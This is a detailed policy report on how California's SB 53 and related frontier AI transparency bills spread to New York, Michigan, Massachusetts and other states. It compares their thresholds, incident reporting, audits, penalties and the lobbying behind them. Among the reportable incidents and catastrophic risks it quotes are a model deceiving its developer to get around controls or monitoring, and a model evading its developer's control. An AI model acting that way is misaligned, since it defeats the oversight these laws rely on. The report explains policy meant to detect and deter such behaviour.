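# How California-style frontier AI transparency bills spread to other US states

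## What SB 1047, SB 53 and the original RAISE Act required

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state laws that require the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts, Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois have introduced similar bills, and Illinois enacted its own in July 2026. The laws cover largely the same handful of companies in every state. Congress can override them all, which is called federal preemption.

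Much of the text in these bills comes from earlier bills. A source bill is one whose wording or structure a later bill reuses, and the three most important here are SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024; SB 53, its successor; and the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, before the governor negotiated a rewrite. The three share some vocabulary, but their requirements differ considerably, so tracing a clause in a later bill means knowing which of them contained it.

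All three bills start with a model's computing power. Most of these bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used the same threshold. Compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, but developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike the model's abilities.

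### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first bill at state or national level to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier AI. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

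Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was a "covered model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could also produce a covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute figures every year. Critics called the threshold rigid, and they were partly right, because the agency could have changed the numbers but could not have replaced compute with another measure.

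SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill set no numerical threshold for "mass casualties".

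Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, and a written safety and security protocol before training began. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, a requirement that later bills revive as the third-party audit. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

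Much of this was disclosure and record-keeping, but the bill's central provision regulated conduct. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could add a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. Those caps come to about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold, and about $100 million and $300 million for a billion-dollar training run.

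The bill would also have applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model and be able to cut them off. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations.

The main complaints, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, were legal exposure for developers, surveillance of cloud customers, and the effect of the shutdown rule on open-source development. The final text partly addressed the last complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. However, the duty of care still covered copies that strangers had fine-tuned, up to the 3 × 10^25 threshold, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) has little means of supervising what strangers do with them. Gluck (2024) reported in *California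 Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among the bill's opponents in Silicon Valley.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also wrote that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions of large models because it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Senator Scott Wiener replied in a statement from his office that Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, and that the veto left the companies under no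 binding restrictions.

In the message, Newsom also made concessions that shaped what came next. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

In the same month as the veto, Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and issued the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill.

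The California Report on Frontier AI Policy starts from a dilemma. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may act too late to prevent harm. The working group that wrote the report proposed policies that produce evidence. AI companies know the most about their own models and publish little of what they know. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score was 31 percent for transparency about risk mitigation and 15 percent for transparency about the effects of models in use. The working group also drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had research on the dangers of their products that the public did not see, but added that it did not assume AI companies had the same motives.

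Under this "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish their safety practices, and outsiders could check them through third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow list of reportable events, with reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They argued that thresholds should not rely on training compute alone, and that compute works best as an easy first filter. They also warned against thresholds based on generic measures of company size, since small firms can build influential models.

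A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations, "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill's opening findings repeat several key principles from the working group's report almost word for word. The group had named three "key instruments to increase transparency": whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing. But the same sentence in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. The act requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

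### SB 53, duty by duty

Wiener had introduced SB 53 earlier in the session and rewrote it in July 2025, weeks after the working group reported. The Assembly amended it again on September 5, and the Senate agreed to the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

Later bills borrow heavily from SB 53's definitions, which are in the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI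 safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

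In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. Yet SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold and places most of its duties on companies that also have large revenues, so in that respect it is narrower than the bill he rejected. It does put a lighter burden on those companies, which suggests that the burden mattered to him at least as much as whom the law covered.

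A large frontier developer's main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of third parties to assess risk, and the dangers of models used inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

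The act requires a developer to describe its own approach in a framework and follow it, but does not specify how safe a model has to be. Breaking the framework is a violation, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to commit a violation than a company with a precise one.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and provide a way to contact them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish this information in a system card, the technical document that leading companies already tend to release with a model. They may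 redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith.

Incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

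- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

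If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, this list would not require the company to tell California. Only the item on deception covers a warning sign before anyone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required the company to report the theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year. Under a federal-equivalence clause, the office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply by meeting the federal standard. The clause applies only to incident reporting, so the framework and transparency report requirements would remain, although Brookings presents it as a general deference to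 comparable federal standards.

Large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This duty exists because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it to the public. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the July draft would have required companies to publish such assessments. Under the final act, the summaries are confidential.

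SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. Large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. SB 1047 had protected a much wider group, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks.

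The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the companies actually covered. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this fine.

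*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law came out weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. Comparing the final act with the July draft shows that it was weakened in at least some places, but not who was responsible. Besides the change on internal use, the draft had let the Attorney General adopt a different coverage threshold, whereas under the final act a state department only advises the legislature on changes.

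### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

New York's RAISE Act predated the final version of SB 53 and was closer to SB 1047. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, Senator Andrew Gounardes carried it in the Senate, and it passed on June 12. Gounardes (2025) compared its requirements to seat belts and airbags.

The text that passed, archived by AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The bill's definition of a frontier model required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, although Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that New York avoided a compute threshold. The definition also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs) if the computing cost more than $5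 million. The bill exempted universities doing academic research.

The original RAISE Act required a large developer to adopt a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, publish a redacted version, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Theft of model weights counted as an incident, even if no one was hurt, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused either by a mass-casualty weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

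Unlike SB 53, the original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from using a frontier model or offering it to others if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could therefore publish everything the state required and still break the law by releasing the model. The bill did not define "unreasonable", and unlike SB 1047, it gave courts no list of factors to consider, so its strictness would have depended on judges and on how willing the Attorney General was to sue.

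The original RAISE Act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. SB 1047's percentage penalties produce the same sums for a model at the $100 million threshold. That may be a coincidence of round numbers, but the bills' shared wording is firmer evidence that New York's bill drew on California's. Both define incidents using the same list of things that can happen to model weights: "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape". Two drafters are very unlikely to have written that list independently. The RAISE Act's fines applied to any breach of its transparency and safety duties, while SB 1047's percentage penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat.

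The bill had been even stronger a few days before it passed. The June 3 version from the New York State Senate included annual independent audits and whistleblower protections. The next version, which the legislative tracker Open States dates to June 9, contained neither. Bommasani and colleagues, publishing on June 17, still listed New York among the states considering annual audits.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act (passed June 2025) |
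|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute; some distilled models |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million for most duties | None |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion |
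| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Safety and security protocol |
| Bar on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party audit | Yearly | No | No |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

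New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The version passed in June never took effect, but legislators in other states could still copy it, as they could SB 1047.

### Three ways for a bill to travel

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that it could become a template unless Congress stepped in. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" when one government's choice affects the choices of others. These bills could plausibly have spread in three ways, each of which should leave different evidence.

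Advocacy groups may have spread the bills from state to state. A group with contacts in several capitols can write a model bill and look for a legislator in each state to introduce it. The California Legislature's official analysis of SB 53 (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. The first two had already worked on SB 1047, and responded to its veto in a joint press release with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). If such groups spread the bills, nearly identical texts should appear within weeks of each other in states whose sponsors have no obvious connection. The texts should also contain clauses that no state has yet enacted, since groups tend to ask for what they want and not only for what has already passed. The same organizations should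 also appear at hearing after hearing.

Legislators can also copy bills without help. Bills are public, and a busy office with no AI specialist has good reason to start from one that another state has already debated. A bill copied this way should appear after the original, probably soon after the original became law and made the news. It should be adapted to its state, with the state's own agencies and penalty scales and an extra section on something the sponsor already cared about. Sometimes a leftover, such as a defined term that the new bill never uses, shows that it was copied. The sponsor will often name the other state openly, because a precedent makes a bill easier to defend.

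A developer that already has to comply with SB 53 loses little if other states copy it but could lose more if they pass something stricter. According to Brookings, Anthropic endorsed the final SB 53 and noted that it largely matched what the company already did, while OpenAI and Google did not oppose it but stressed the need for federal preemption to avoid fragmented state rules. Industry influence should show more in how bills change than in the bills legislators introduce. Late amendments would bring a bill closer to SB 53 by cutting penalties, dropping audits and bans on release, or adding a federal-equivalence clause, and company witnesses would move from opposition to support as the bill changed. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, describes New York's rewrite as bringing the state "neatly into alignment with California". The rewrite fits this pattern, though a governor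 might want alignment for reasons unrelated to industry.

If a later bill repeats SB 53's definitions, we learn almost nothing about who brought it, because advocates sponsored SB 53, a leading company endorsed it, and any legislator can download it. Departures from SB 53 are more useful evidence. A company that prefers the California version is unlikely to have proposed an audit requirement, and if the requirement is dropped in committee, the group that asked for it is unlikely to be responsible.

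Dates and vocabulary can also rule out possible sources for a bill. The July draft of SB 53 used the term "safety and security protocol", and the final act uses "frontier AI framework", so a bill with the older term probably draws on SB 1047, the RAISE Act or an early draft of SB 53. The Michigan bill of June 2025 cannot be based on the final text of SB 53, which California finished in September.

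Testimony is the most direct evidence and the easiest to distort. Advocacy groups have donors who like to hear that the group wrote the law, legislators like to take credit for writing it themselves, and companies like to appear cooperative. A statement is most credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a sponsor admits that an outside group supplied the draft.

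## How New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California

In December 2025, six months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its whole text with California's SB 53. The bill's sponsors won some changes to her draft, but most of the final law comes from SB 53. This is the first case of a frontier AI law spreading to another state. New York's reasons for copying the law are less clear than what it copied or whose office proposed it.

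### A second bill that repealed the first

A New York governor who objects to parts of a bill can send its sponsors a set of edits, known as a redline. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to make the changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill, veto it or reach such an agreement. The sponsors, who had already waited six months, therefore had less than two weeks to negotiate.

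Hochul signed the June text on December 19. In her approval memo, she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). She wrote that she was signing because the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

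The chapter amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (A 9449 in the Assembly), repeals the entire article of law that the June bill created and adds a new one under the same name. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53.

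### What New York copied

SB 53's main chapter, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines twelve terms, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer". New York's amendment repeats all twelve definitions, changing only formatting and a cross-reference. It also requires a frontier AI framework to cover the same ten topics, and its rules on transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements are nearly identical to California's.

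New York's law also contains a cross-reference error that shows its drafters worked from California's text. California puts the duty to send summaries of risks from internal use to the state in the same section as the framework requirements, and a later clause exempts those summaries from public records law by citing that section. New York moved the duty to a separate section on reporting, but its exemption still cites the section on frameworks, which contains no such duty.

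The amendment also adopts SB 53's federal-equivalence clause, which lets companies comply with a designated federal rule instead of the state's. As in California, the clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, though *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes it as applying to the state's requirements generally. New York adds that a company using the clause must send the state copies of its federal reports.

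### What the June text lost

The most important provision New York dropped was the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also required "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk, and New York dropped that requirement too. New York law now does not directly stop a company from releasing a model that its own tests show is dangerous. The company must summarize the results and follow its own framework, which may or may not rule out the release.

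The amendment also changed which companies must comply by replacing the June text's computing-cost test with California's revenue test. This leaves out well-funded companies with little revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which was thought to be doing large training runs without revenue.

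The rewrite also removed the clause on distilled models. The clause's supporters had wanted it to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, and a source quoted in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said the governor's office had "just let China off the hook". But the June text may not have covered DeepSeek anyway. A company that distilled a frontier model had duties only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training such models, and it is not obvious that DeepSeek had.

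The final law also uses California's list of critical safety incidents, so a theft of model weights no longer counts unless it causes death or injury. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to the same narrow set of events.

The new article also took some tools away from the Attorney General. It dropped the June provisions that let the office ask a court for an injunction and see a company's safety protocol almost unredacted on request, along with the requirement that companies keep detailed test records.

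Legislators dropped annual audits and employee protections from the RAISE Act before it passed in June, according to New York State Senate records, so Hochul's later amendment could not have removed them. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) nevertheless lists both among the provisions the amendment removed, and another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the audit as a current requirement.

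Omitting a whistleblower section was still a choice, because SB 53 has one and New York copied so much of the rest. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the likely reason is that New York already has general whistleblower protections that may apply. California also put its section in the Labor Code, apart from the rest of the act, which would have made it easy to leave out. We can't tell from either explanation who decided to omit it.

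### What the sponsors won back

Several news outlets described Hochul's draft before she signed, and reporters at City & State saw a copy. Comparing the draft with the final law shows what the sponsors, Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, gained by negotiating.

| | June 2025 text | Hochul's draft, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main company test | $100 million in compute | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
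| Bar on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | No |
| Special rule for distilled models | Yes | No | No |
| Safety document | Protections that would reduce the risk | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Reasonable belief triggers a report | Yes | No | Yes |
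| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The small changes to the safety document may matter in court. A company can describe its "approach" to cybersecurity in generalities, but the words "in detail" give the Attorney General grounds to argue that such a description breaks the law. The changes also help trace later bills, because one that contains both "in detail" and "handles" probably comes from New York and not directly from California.

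The new oversight office could matter more. It sits within the Department of Financial Services, and large frontier developers fund it through fees. Before building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to do so. California lets developers set any reasonable schedule for reporting on internal risks, but in New York any schedule other than every three months needs the office's approval.

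The office can also write regulations, including additional reporting or publication requirements, a power that SB 53 did not give any California agency. For example, it could require a company to provide more information after an incident. Restoring the ban on unreasonably risky releases through regulation would be difficult, because the ban is neither a reporting nor a publication requirement.

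Some of the June text remained without much attention. The law still applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, a limit SB 53 does not have. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests this limit could help the law survive a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce.

### Who asked for California's text

Some industry groups wanted to stop the bill. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress called on Hochul to veto it, Transformer reported in October 2025. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was also pressing her to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

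Tech:NYC, which represents New York's tech industry, asked for the RAISE Act to align with California's law, SB 53. Its president, Julie Samuels, said in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) that if New York adopted a framework similar to California's, "we've just created a national standard". Axios reported that AI companies and startups were also suggesting that the bill follow SB 53 more closely. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

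Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC, the local trade group, had asked. The group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, but the draft did not reflect those preferences. If that is right, the governor's office was not simply following the group's instructions.

In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. He said both governors worried that their states would lose AI business if the laws were too strict. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had watered down New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico.

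Lehane and Calvin are opponents, so their agreement is some evidence. But Lehane, as a lobbyist, has reason to exaggerate his influence, and Calvin, as an advocate, has reason to blame a powerful company. Neither offered a document showing what OpenAI asked for or when. I think OpenAI was very likely involved, but it is unproven that its role was decisive.

Campaign money is weaker evidence because it came from both sides. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of the bill held one too, and according to Lapowsky, a fundraiser held by Bores raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect the governor's decisions.

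Hochul gave partial reasons for the shift, though Phillips-Robins and Singer write that she gave no public explanation. Besides the memo's complaint about specificity, she said that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest another reason, that SB 53 seemed less vulnerable to industry blowback.

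The complaint about specificity was reasonable, since the June text never defined an "unreasonable" risk. But Hochul also proposed changing the 72-hour deadline to 15 days and the $10 million fine to $1 million, and those terms were already specific. The wish for a common standard, which Tech:NYC had also asked for, explains those changes better.

### Imitation, pressure or a bargain

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", the tendency of California's rules to become the standard elsewhere. Only ten weeks passed between Newsom's signature on SB 53 and Hochul's redline. But the term usually describes strict California rules, such as those on car emissions, leading other places to raise their standards. New York's legislature had already passed a bill stricter than California's law, and the state then weakened it to match.

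Simple imitation is a poor explanation for New York's rewrite, because the legislature had already debated, amended and passed its own bill and didn't need to borrow one to save work. Hochul used SB 53 to replace a text she did not want to sign, and most of her changes went in the direction industry preferred.

She may also have had her own reasons for the change. On December 11, during the negotiations, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he objected to "50 discordant" state standards. A New York law that matched California's made that objection harder to sustain. Still, Phillips-Robins and Singer write that many observers saw the change as a concession to the tech industry.

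The sponsors compromised to save the bill. Route Fifty's sources thought a veto was likely if the draft was Hochul's final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53. But people in a negotiation have reason to exaggerate the risk of failure, and insiders had told Transformer in October that an outright veto was unlikely. Hochul eventually gave way on the deadline, the wording of the frameworks and the fines for repeat violations, and the sponsors gave up the release ban and the compute-based test.

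Supporters had tried to prevent this. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, urged New Yorkers to help the bill pass "without being amended to parity with SB 53". One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill. Bores blamed the draft on pressure from Big Tech, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*.

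The sponsors presented the deal as a victory. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". New York's law was stronger than California's on incident deadlines, fines and the regulator's powers, but weaker on whistleblower protections.

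## Two bills with different sources, in Michigan and Massachusetts

Neither Michigan nor Massachusetts has enacted a frontier AI law, but both have had bills since 2025. Michigan's House Bill 4668 closely follows an Illinois bill that had stalled two months earlier. Massachusetts Senate Bill 2630 reproduces California's SB 53, and a committee filed it nine days after Newsom signed that law. Both bills also stalled. The Massachusetts text returned in 2026 as part of a large economic development bill, with a new requirement that outside experts evaluate the leading companies' models at least every 120 days. Anthropic supports that requirement and OpenAI opposes it.

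### What Michigan's bill would require

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 on June 24, 2025, twelve days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a large developer as one that has developed a foundation model using at least $5 million of computing and has used at least $100 million of computing on such models in the past 12 months. A developer must meet both thresholds, although *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, by the Lansing news service MIRS, presented them as alternatives, which would bring in many smaller companies. Like the version of the RAISE Act passed in June, the bill has no revenue test.

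A large developer would have to publish and follow a safety and security protocol for "critical risks". These resemble SB 53's catastrophic risks, but the threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer would also have to publish a report on its risk assessments every 90 days. If the situation had changed, the report would have to describe the capabilities of the developer's most dangerous model without safeguards, even if that model had not been released. California keeps assessments of internal use confidential.

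Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its protocol, and the company would have to publish the auditor's report. The auditor would also have to identify any parts of the protocol that were too unclear to check for compliance. This would discourage the vague frameworks that SB 53 tends to reward.

The bill is also weaker than the June RAISE Act. It does not ban unreasonably risky releases, and as Phillips-Robins and Singer note, it does not require companies to report incidents. A company only has to state in its protocol when it would report one and to whom. The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation and, if a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, could ask a court for an injunction, which might stop a release. The fines are for breaking the rules on protocols, reports and audits, whether or not an attack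 happens, so Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) overstates the bill's reach when it describes companies as liable for preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Whistleblowers would have less protection than in California. If a company retaliated against an employee who was about to report a critical risk, the employee would have to prove that intention by clear and convincing evidence. The fine for violating the whistleblower section would be at most $500.

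### An Illinois draft in Michigan

Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to Illinois's HB 3506 than to New York's RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government called the RAISE Act "similar legislation", and it shares HB 4668's figures of 100 casualties, $1 billion and $100 million. But Representative Daniel Didech introduced the Illinois bill in February 2025, before the RAISE Act existed, and the copy in AGORA's *Illinois HB 3506 (AI Safety and Security Protocol Act)* (2025) contains much of Michigan's bill almost word for word. Didech rewrote HB 3506 in April, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), and Michigan's text matches parts of each version.

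| | Illinois, February 2025 | Illinois, April 2025 | Michigan, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost test | $100 million on one model | $5 million on one model and $100 million in 12 months | $5 million on one model and $100 million in 12 months |
| Regular report | Every 90 days | Every 180 days | Every 90 days |
| Auditor's report | Company publishes it | Company keeps it for the Attorney General | Company publishes it |
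| Auditor may redact the report | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor's expertise | Not specified | Compliance and technical safety | Compliance and technical safety |

Lightner's Michigan bill probably has this mixture because it comes from a draft written between February and April. The April version lets the auditor redact the report before the company publishes it, but no longer requires the company to publish it. The redaction clause looks like a leftover from a draft that did require publication, and Lightner's bill has both the clause and the requirement. The source could be Didech's first amendment, which anyone could have downloaded, or a text that circulated privately.

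Michigan's bill leaves out Illinois' opening findings and list of factors for judging whether a developer has broken its common law duty of care. It also takes a sentence that limits when a company is responsible for harm done by someone else and lists it as a fourth kind of incident, where it makes little sense.

A legislator is more likely to have got Didech's bill from an advocacy group than to have found it alone. The Illinois House had sent it back to the Rules Committee on April 11, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), whereas New York's bill had just passed and was in the news. The yearly audit also suggests an advocacy group was involved, since no state had enacted one.

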